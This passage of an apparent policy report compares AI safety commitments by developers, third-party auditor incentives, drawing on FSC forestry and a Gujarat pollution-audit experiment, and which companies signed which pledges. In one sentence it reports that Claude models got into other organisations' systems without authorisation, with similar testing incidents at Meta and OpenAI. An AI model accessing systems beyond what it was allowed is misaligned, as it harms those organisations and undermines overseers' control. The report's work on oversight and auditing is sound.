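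In another part of her thesis, Isman used FSC's published audit reports to try to tell whether certifiers that reported fewer violations were lenient or had better clients. FSC leaves inspections to competing certifiers. A forest manager hires one of them, which audits the forest every year and reports violations that the manager must correct to keep the certificate. Isman collected more than 6,000 yearly observations from the Americas and large parts of Asia for 2015 to 2019. She also surveyed forest managers in 24 languages and obtained over 380 figures for the fees they paid.

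Her model has three stages, which repeat every year. Certifiers first set their prices. Forest managers then decide whether to seek a certificate and, if so, from whom. The certifier then detects and reports a fraction of the violations, and this fraction is its rigour. Since nobody can see how many violations there are, Isman could only estimate how rigorous certifiers were relative to one another. She adjusted for many characteristics of the forests and audits, and for the possibility that worse-run forests seek out less rigorous certifiers.

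Other things being equal, the least rigorous certifier reported about a third as many violations as the most rigorous. Forest managers were willing to pay over $4,000 more, or about 40% of the average fee, for a certifier that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. They would pay a similar amount to avoid changing certifier, which limited how much they shopped around. Inspection of a certifier by FSC's accreditation body, which licenses certifiers, was associated with twice as many reported violations.

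Isman then simulated stricter enforcement. If the accreditation body suspended the most lenient certifier, participation would fall by almost 6%, but total quality across certified and uncertified forests would still rise by 2.5%. Raising the minimum level of rigour would also improve quality at first, but beyond an increase of roughly 250%, so many managers would leave that overall quality would end up lower than before. "Quality" here means the expected number of violations reported, on the reasoning that managers must correct them, so the simulations don't measure the condition of the forests. The exact turning point also depends on the model's assumptions.

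### An experiment that took the choice away

The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that they hire and pay. The system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed new approval every two years, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently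 not taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
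- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

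Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

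A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from truthful audits.

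The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Random assignment might have achieved little if the fee had stayed too low to pay for real measurements, and higher pay alone might have left auditors just as eager to please. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments in the second year improved reporting further. The results also come from a compulsory scheme. About 30% of the plants failed to file an audit in a typical year, and the new system didn't significantly change that share. FSC can't count on the same, because its members are free to leave.

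### When choice lowered standards

Choice did most harm where customers couldn't tell a strict option from a lenient one. Every FSC certifier awards the same label, so a forest manager can pick a lenient one without putting off buyers. FSC and SFI have different labels, so campaigners could criticise one and retailers could ask for the other. Home Depot, a large American chain and a customer of Irving's, committed in 1999 to buying FSC-certified wood. Rules with different names can still diverge, as the American forest rules did, but buyers who care can at least see which rules their wood meets.

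Inspections were also weaker where a company could replace an inspector it disliked and nobody repeated the inspector's work. Gujarat's limit on how long an auditor could serve a plant did not solve this, since each new auditor still needed to please its clients. Checks on auditors seem to have helped in both Gujarat and forestry. The checkers need the right incentives too, and Isman argued from a separate theoretical model that accreditation bodies shouldn't be run for profit. The Accord instead gave unions, whose members' lives were at risk, the power to enforce its promises.

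Frontier AI developers that signed the 2026 White House Accord have to hire outside auditors. If each developer selects and pays its own auditor and can replace it, the auditor will have much the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. Those incentives may be stronger in AI, because there are only about a dozen potential clients and losing one could be ruinous. But with so few developers, outsiders could easily notice if one changed auditors after a bad report, as long as appointments and reports were public.

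A common fund could pay AI auditors, and an independent body could assign them. Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy, because engineers there measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with standard equipment, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks from AI models. Developers can also leave a voluntary accord if its auditors become too strict, so a government would probably have to make the audits compulsory to get Gujarat's results.

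## What the AI commitments demand, compared item by item

An auditor can only check what a company has promised, and AI developers have made quite different promises in different forums. To show that a developer chose the weakest text, we first have to determine which text is weakest. Five of the texts cover enough of the same topics to compare.

The commitments vary greatly in length and tone. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises and explains each in a paragraph or so. The G7 code has eleven actions, from identifying risks to protecting the data that goes into a model. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the policy group CAIDP, summarises each in a few words. The preamble to the code, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, describes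 it as "voluntary guidance" that companies "should" follow. The Seoul text has eight numbered commitments, phrased as things companies "will" do. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) alone has ten commitments, divided into more specific measures. The 2026 Accord fills one page, not counting the signatures.

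In the table, "none" means the text doesn't cover the item. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Item | White House (2023) | G7 code (2023) | Seoul (2024) | EU safety chapter (2025) | Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, control of physical systems, bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias, threats to democracy and rights | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and others the company identifies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that break into systems |
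| Thresholds and duty to stop | None | No thresholds; a general warning against unacceptable systems | Company sets thresholds and stops if it can't stay below them | Company sets risk tiers and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | None |
| Outside evaluation | Testing by outside experts for major new models | Outside testing recommended | Outside testing; other reviews "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Independent auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
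| Publication | Report on each major new model | Report on each major new model; risk policies | Safety framework and how the company applies it | Full documents to the AI Office; public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk | None |
| Incident reporting | Shared information about risks | Shared incident reports, no deadline | "Work toward information sharing" | To the authorities, within 2 to 15 days | None |
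| Security of model weights | Access only for staff who need it; insider-threat programme | Physical, cyber and insider-threat safeguards | Cyber and insider-threat safeguards | Safeguards matched to the attackers the company expects | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | None | Basic measures, as examples of good practice | None |
| Monitoring and internal oversight | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Watch for flaws and misuse after release | Track how close a model is to the thresholds; assign responsibility | Monitor after release; assign responsibility up to the board | Monitor in training and use; internal checking team; board committee |
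| Consequence of breach | None | None | None | Loss of the code's benefits; fines for breaking the AI Act | None |

Three other sets of commitments don't fit the comparison. The New Delhi promises concern usage data and under-represented languages, and barely overlap with these nine items. The Chinese commitments of December 2024 do overlap, for instance on testing models before release, but they come from a national association that few foreign developers would consider joining. The US government's testing arrangements might be the most demanding, but outsiders can't read their terms.

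### How much the texts leave to the company

The 2023 White House text is unusually specific about what to test for. Companies promised to give "significant attention" to whether a model lowers the barriers to making weapons, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can copy itself, or can control physical systems. Seoul's signatories promised to deal with "severe risks" and may decide for themselves what those are. The Accord gives three examples and adds that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The signatories had a recent reason to add this, since Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing, as Mascellino reported.

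Only the Seoul text and the EU chapter require thresholds. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, a signatory has to state when a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that point and give specific examples. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. If it can't keep the risk below the threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The EU chapter is much the same, but the company also has to justify its judgement to the AI Office.

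In both cases the company sets the threshold. Suppose one developer would stop if its model could help a trained biologist reproduce a known virus, and another only if its model could help a beginner create a new one. Both could sign and keep the Seoul commitments, but the first would have to stop much earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a research institute in Washington, considers this decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, but points out that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have decided differently.

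"Outside evaluation" can mean red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what it can do and how its safeguards fail, or an audit, in which they check whether a company's procedures work. The White House and Seoul texts include external red-teaming, while the Accord provides for something closer to an audit. Seoul's signatories must also explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing risks and in checking whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company could meet that clause by saying that it doesn't involve them.

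According to CSIS, the EU chapter requires independent evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Even with these exceptions, the requirement caused a heated dispute. Industry representatives argued that it went beyond the AI Act, which doesn't require outside evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

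The texts also differ in who receives information. Under the White House commitments, companies publish a report on every significant new model in scope, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. Seoul's signatories publish a framework and explain how they apply it, but may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. Signatories to the EU chapter give their full framework and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Accord has no publication clause, although its signatories expect their controls and audits to give the public confidence.

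Of the five texts, only the EU chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Its provisions on whistleblowers are thin by comparison, but CSIS notes that a separate, fairly strict EU directive already protects them.

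### The Accord's four layers and its timetable

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of the Accord's provisions. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. (Alignment means how far a model does what its developers intend.)
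- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text includes no penalties and no procedure for complaints or for expelling a company that breaks its commitments.

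Lawyers could argue over whether the companies promised anything. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated binding agreements with companies over foreign investment, criticised this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin regards both words as unfalsifiable and would have replaced them with "will" or "shall". Martin also correctly called the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. The Accord uses "will" only for the regular meetings, but a later sentence is firmer than the ones Martin criticised. After mentioning possible legislation, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company would plainly break the Accord if it never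 hired an auditor, but might not if it hired an undemanding one.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

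These dates make the Accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether each company has an auditor. They are less useful for judging how good the audits will be. Stan pointed out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so the auditors may have little to check against at first. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully find that every control works as intended even if the controls were designed to do little.

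### When one text counts as stricter

A reader can apply the rule given earlier (at least as much on every item, and more on at least one) by going through the table row by row. A commitment that doesn't mention an item counts as requiring nothing on it.

This is a hard test to pass. If a coin toss decided which of two texts was stricter on each of nine items, the same text would be stricter on all nine in only about one pair in 256. Drafters borrow from other texts, and real texts tie on many items, which makes a ranking more likely, but most pairs will still fail. A ranking also depends on which items are listed. For example, the White House, G7 and Seoul texts all include promises to label AI-generated content, but the EU safety chapter does not, because a different part of the AI Act deals with labelling. Adding labelling as a tenth item would count against the EU chapter.

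A points system would rank every pair, but the ranking would mostly depend on how many points somebody chose to give a board committee compared with a published threshold. The stricter-text rule avoids that choice by leaving a pair unranked when each text is stricter on some items.

The Seoul text comes close to being stricter than the White House text. One of its sentences repeats the headings of all eight White House promises, and its numbered commitments add thresholds and a published framework. But it leaves out some detail. The White House text limits access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and lists the dangers that red teams should examine. On these points, Seoul's signatories promised only to invest in cybersecurity and to test for "severe and novel threats".

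#### Seoul and the EU safety chapter

The EU chapter requires more than the Seoul text on seven of the nine items. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess, whereas Seoul's signatories can define severe risks as they like. It also adds deadlines for reporting incidents, more exact security requirements, some whistleblower protection and organised monitoring after release, and it has the legal backing of the AI Act. Its requirement for outside evaluation has exceptions that the Seoul text lacks, but it specifies who counts as an independent evaluator and what access they need. Seoul's signatories could satisfy their promise of external red-teaming with a short exercise by a friendly contractor.

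The two are about equally demanding on thresholds, since both leave the company to set them and require it to stop if the remaining risk is too high.

Publication is the exception, because a Seoul signatory has to publish its framework. An EU signatory may have to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce risk. Under a literal reading of the rule, the two sets of commitments therefore can't be ranked. If the item were "disclosure to anyone outside the company", the EU chapter would be stricter overall, because the AI Office gets the full documents and can ask questions about them.

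The difference on publication matters to researchers and journalists, who can't read what developers submit to the AI Office. It is unlikely to matter much to a developer choosing between the two texts, because a company that has already written a framework for the AI Office can post a version online at little cost. Almost all the expensive requirements are in the EU chapter. A developer that accepted the Seoul text and refused the EU chapter would therefore have chosen the less demanding text overall, although the Seoul text is not weaker on every item.

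#### Seoul and the Accord

The Seoul text and the Accord can't be ranked, because each demands more than the other on some items. The Seoul text covers thresholds, publication and the security of model weights, none of which the Accord mentions. The Accord is stricter on outside checks of a company's controls and on board oversight, while Seoul's signatories only have to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" and explain what part outsiders play. Neither text sets a deadline for reporting incidents, protects whistleblowers or includes a penalty.

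Whether auditors and a board committee protect the public better than a published framework depends on how companies are likely to fail. If developers write sensible frameworks and then ignore them, auditors and a board committee could catch the problem, while a published framework might just look reassuring. If developers follow their frameworks faithfully but set the thresholds too high, an auditor would find nothing wrong. Outside experts could criticise the thresholds, but only if the company had published them.

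The two sets of promises would work better together. An auditor hired under the Accord could check whether a company follows the framework it published under the Seoul commitments, and the public could read that framework even if it never saw the audit. The Accord does not require this check, however. A developer that signed both did not move to a weaker text.

### State laws as a yardstick

Some American states have turned similar ideas into law, and these laws help show how demanding the voluntary commitments are. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois had recently approved SB 315 when CSIS wrote. All three concern severe harm from the most powerful models, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks with little human control, and loss of control over the AI itself. They set the threshold for catastrophe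 at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU chapter covers considerably more, including large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

The laws require more on incidents than the American and international pledges do. In California and Illinois, a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's normal limit is 72 hours. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, while New York's legislators removed that protection from RAISE before it was final. A large developer in California has to follow the framework it publishes and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the law.

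The laws differ on outside evaluation. New York legislators included a compulsory third-party evaluation in early versions of RAISE but removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, and evaluators there must also report a developer's failures to comply and can face penalties themselves. The Accord is therefore stricter than California or New York law on this item, though its auditors have no legal duty to report anything to the public or the state.

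The voluntary texts also go further on withholding high-risk models. An earlier version of RAISE would have forbidden developers to deploy such models in New York, but neither the final Act nor SB 53 includes this ban. Developers that accept the Seoul commitments have promised to hold these models back. That promise is weaker than a prohibition a court can enforce, because the company interprets it for itself. But it means that SB 53 is not stricter than the Seoul text under the rule used here, even though most people would consider a statute with fines tougher.

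### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

The CSIS study is the most systematic attempt to compare texts of this kind, and its analysis runs to June 2026. It covers six state bills: the three just described, California's vetoed SB 1047, and one each from Michigan and Massachusetts. It also covers the EU safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework. The researchers, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' documents because Anthropic had offered it to legislators as a model for laws. They recorded which measures appear in each text and compared whom and what the measures cover.

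All nine texts require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often in redacted form), assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also require security against theft or unauthorised access. The omission surprised Caroli and Mehta, given how valuable model weights are to a developer.

Much of this agreement probably comes from the small number of people involved. The same companies, academics and campaign groups advised on many of these texts between 2023 and 2025. Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and began work on the EU code soon after California's governor vetoed the bill. The nine texts with the same four elements are therefore not independent judgements that those elements are enough. Caroli and Mehta describe the most widely accepted measures as the minimum that everyone involved could agree on.

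The texts differ far more in scope. CSIS found four kinds of difference:

- SB 53 and RAISE put duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would have extended them to companies that supply computing power and to auditors.
- The two laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. The EU's top tier starts at 10²⁵, a tenth of that, and the AI Office can also add smaller models.
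- The state bills concentrate on weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control. The EU chapter adds harm to society.
- The state bills define catastrophe by deaths or damage on a very large scale, while the EU counts less extreme events as serious incidents, including the death of one person.

The EU's lower threshold for training operations means that its rules cover more models than California's. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the EU rules cover about eighteen models and California's cover three. Both totals are probably too low, because developers often keep their training figures secret. Two texts can therefore require the same safety framework but apply to quite different companies, which a table of duties, including the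 one above, doesn't show.

CSIS concluded that the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal were the lightest of the nine. This may suggest that companies prefer weak texts, since Anthropic wrote one of the two and companies probably negotiated over the other in the weeks before the summit. But Caroli and Mehta argue that a company that endorses a light text doesn't necessarily want to do as little as possible about safety. It may want flexible rules so that it can choose methods that suit its products, organisation and business model.

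This is a reasonable reply, but the CSIS comparison can't test it, because a company that wants freedom to do safety work in its own way would ask for the same text as one that wants freedom to skip it. For example, CSIS reports that industry opposed compulsory evaluation in state bills, yet six companies accepted an outside auditor in the Accord. They may have objected only to legislators writing the details, or they may have found outside checks acceptable once they could pick the auditor and faced no penalty. CSIS refers to industry as a whole, so the six may not be the companies that lobbied against the bills.

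The label "lightest" also needs qualifying, because CSIS looked mainly at which measures appear. The Seoul text lacks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and other items common in the bills, but it includes a promise not to deploy a dangerous model, which the state laws do not. Anthropic's proposal was meant as a legal minimum for the largest developers, so it doesn't show what Anthropic does itself or would accept in a voluntary code.

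An undemanding text can still affect more than the companies that sign or support it. Caroli and Mehta noticed that after California passed the milder final version of SB 53, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. They suggest that the first law became a benchmark that was hard to exceed. If so, a developer may gain more by influencing an early text than by choosing carefully among later ones, and its signatures on the later ones would not reveal that influence.

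### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The voluntary federal review under the June 2026 executive order applies to what the order calls "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The administration had considered a stricter review. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked of a process in which companies would release models only after they had been "proven safe".

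In September, 28 organisations led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and said Congress needed to read it before writing its own rules. It is unclear whether the administration has since published the framework.

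Outsiders cannot add this forum to the table without seeing the text. It could be the strictest of the American commitments, because officials examine the model instead of relying on a company's promise. It could also be a brief look at a nearly finished product, with no standard to meet and no consequence for failing. If a developer cited the review as a reason to decline another commitment, neither legislators nor the public could check whether the two overlap.

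## Which developers signed which commitments

The record is mixed on whether AI developers choose the weakest commitments on offer. If they did, stricter texts would have fewer signatories, but six of twelve leading developers signed the whole EU general-purpose code, the most demanding of the texts compared above. Three of those six did not sign the much lighter White House Accord, although one of the three, Mistral, may not have been invited. Meta comes closest to the pattern of choosing the weakest commitments.

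### The record up to December 2026

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies that made commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia joined that September in a second group of eight, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them all. The UK government announced 16 signatories at the Seoul summit and had added four more by February 2025. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists all 20 on its web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

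In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the EU general-purpose code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that some 26 companies had signed by the start of August 2025. The list has become slightly shorter since then, but it still includes all the large developers that Kroet named.

The EU published a second code in June 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The AI Act requires companies to mark the images, audio, video and text that their systems produce, and the code sets out how. Section 1 is for companies that provide such systems, and Section 2 is for organisations that use them, such as newspapers and advertisers. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, according to the European Commission.

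In the table below, "declined" means the company publicly refused. "Not signed" means the company is missing from a list that any eligible company could join. "Unknown" means the company isn't among the announced participants and it is unclear whether the host invited it. "Not invited" is an inference about Chinese developers and the American forums, whose hosts picked the participants. This inference is fairly safe for the Accord, since President Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety that same week (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

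| Developer | White House (2023) | Seoul (May 2024) | US testing agreement | EU general-purpose code (from July 2025) | EU marking code, Section 1 (from June 2026) | Accord (Sept 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed, July | Signed | Aug 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed, July | Signed | Aug 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed, July | Signed | 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
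| Microsoft | Signed, July | Signed | 2026 | Signed | Signed | Attended, not signed |
| Amazon | Signed, July | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Not signed | Attended, not signed |
| Meta | Signed, July | Signed | Unknown | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Unknown | Signed | 2026 | One chapter | Not signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed, Sept | Signed by Feb 2025 | Unknown | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
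| Mistral | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Signed | Signed | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Not invited | Unknown | Not invited | Not signed | Not signed | Not invited |
| Alibaba | Not invited | Unknown | Not invited | Not signed | Not signed | Not invited |
| Zhipu | Not invited | Signed | Not invited | Not signed | Not signed | Not invited |

Elon Musk signed the Accord for xAI. Basu listed the company as xAI, while The Jerusalem Post called it SpaceX in December. Neither name is on the EU's list of signatories to the marking code. The Commission updates both EU lists as it confirms signatures, so a very recent signature could be missing.

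### Do signatures thin out as the texts get stricter?

The Seoul commitments, the EU code's safety chapter and the Accord are the fairest to compare because they all deal with severe risks from the most capable models. The EU chapter requires the most on nearly every item.

| Texts compared | Signed both | Only the lighter text | Only the EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul and EU safety chapter, all twelve developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral | Meta, Nvidia, Zhipu | None |
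| Accord and EU safety chapter, eight American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Meta, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon |

The first row gives the claim some support. Ten developers accepted the Seoul text but only seven accepted the stricter one, and none accepted only the stricter one. The second row does not support the claim, because the same number of American developers signed only the EU chapter as signed only the Accord.

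The seven signatures on the EU chapter should count for somewhat less, because signing brings lighter supervision of duties that the AI Act imposes anyway. Google signed despite reservations. Kent Walker, who runs global affairs for its parent company, Alphabet, warned in the week of signing that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", as Kroet reported. Even so, a developer that wanted to promise as little as possible could have refused to sign, as Meta had just done.

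If developers choose the weakest text, it is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the White House lunch at which the other companies agreed to it. A draft had circulated beforehand. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been able to sign for the company, but Nadella could have signed for Microsoft. The Accord would have required little of them. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six signatories already followed several of its practices. The group was also broad enough to include Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. In December the administration's deadlines still applied to the same six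 companies.

Microsoft and Amazon accepted the more demanding commitment but not the less demanding Accord. Perhaps they thought the Accord added nothing to what they had already promised, or disliked adopting a competitor's draft.

### Meta's refusals and signatures

Meta signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. The EU published its general-purpose AI code on 10 July 2025, and about a week later Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign. He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The company warned that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Weatherbed, *Meta snubs the EU's voluntary AI guidelines*).

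These complaints had some basis. The code calls for outside evaluations that the Act does not require, and signing does not guarantee that the Commission will consider a company compliant. But other developers signed the same code. Meta could also have accepted only one or two chapters, as xAI did. Since it signed none, it either objected to all three or saw too little benefit in signing only some.

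A year later Meta signed the EU's marking code. Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy in Europe, explained why in a company statement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). He wrote that Meta had been working on identifying and labelling AI-generated content since February 2024, had recently released a trial version of a tool to detect images made with its own AI, and was developing shared methods with other companies through industry bodies. He also cautioned that too many different labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. Meta signed only Section 1, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

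Meta's two decisions are useful to compare because the codes are so similar. The Commission's AI Office oversees both, and both help companies comply with the AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta signed the second code, so a general aversion to the EU as a forum does not explain why it stayed out of the first.

The marking code would cost Meta less to follow than the general-purpose code, since Meta was already doing much of what it requires. The timing of penalties also differed. The marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026, within days of Meta's announcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land reported that Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be almost $7 billion. When Meta refused the general-purpose code in July 2025,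 the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for another year.

If the threat of fines were the main reason, Meta should have become more interested in the general-purpose code once the power to impose them began, also on 2 August 2026. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September, but a month is a short time for a large company to reverse a public refusal, so later lists will be a better test.

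Meta's conduct in Washington makes its record look worse. In May 2026 the administration was preparing an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models but no licensing system. Sources told Semafor that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded the White House to put it on hold. One source said OpenAI supported the order. The order that followed in June set up a voluntary framework.

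Zuckerberg came up with the Accord in September. Stan, drawing on reports in Semafor and Politico, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

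When Meta signed the Accord, the stricter EU code on the same subject was still open for signature. Meta chose the Accord, which its own chief executive had drafted and which has no deadlines or penalties, and did not sign the EU code. Its record fits the definition of forum shopping better than any other developer's, but the fit is imperfect. The accounts of what happened in May and September rest largely on unnamed sources, and the Accord contains an outside check on companies' controls that Meta could easily have left out. Meta is also known to have refused only one stricter text on this subject, so its record doesn't show a repeated pattern.

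### Amazon, xAI and Nvidia

Amazon made the opposite choices to Meta in the EU. It signed the whole general-purpose code but is not on the list of signatories to the marking code. The marking code is open to anyone whose system can generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Amazon sells models that do this, as does xAI, which is also not on the list, and both companies must still mark their output.

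The two EU codes are hard to rank because they cover different subjects, but the marking code is surely narrower. If Amazon were looking for the easiest commitments, it would be odd to sign the code with three chapters on documentation, copyright and severe risks but not the one on marking. It may have been satisfied with its own methods of compliance, or it may have been slow to sign.

xAI's choices seem to depend on the subject. It accepted the Seoul commitments, the EU's safety chapter, government testing and the Accord, all of which concern severe risks. It stayed out of the EU's texts on transparency, copyright and the marking of content. This is what the research on overlapping institutions would lead us to expect, and it means that xAI can't simply be placed somewhere on a scale from lenient to strict.

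Nvidia signed every pledge in the table that had no legal backing and neither of the EU codes, which appears to fit the suspicion of forum shopping. But it may have had little reason to sign the EU's safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and may not place such a model on the European market. The other two chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models of any size, so this explains only part of why Nvidia didn't sign.

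### Who lets the government test its models

Testing agreements require more of a developer than a promise does. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, and had reached further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CSIS, the three newer agreements came in the months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026.

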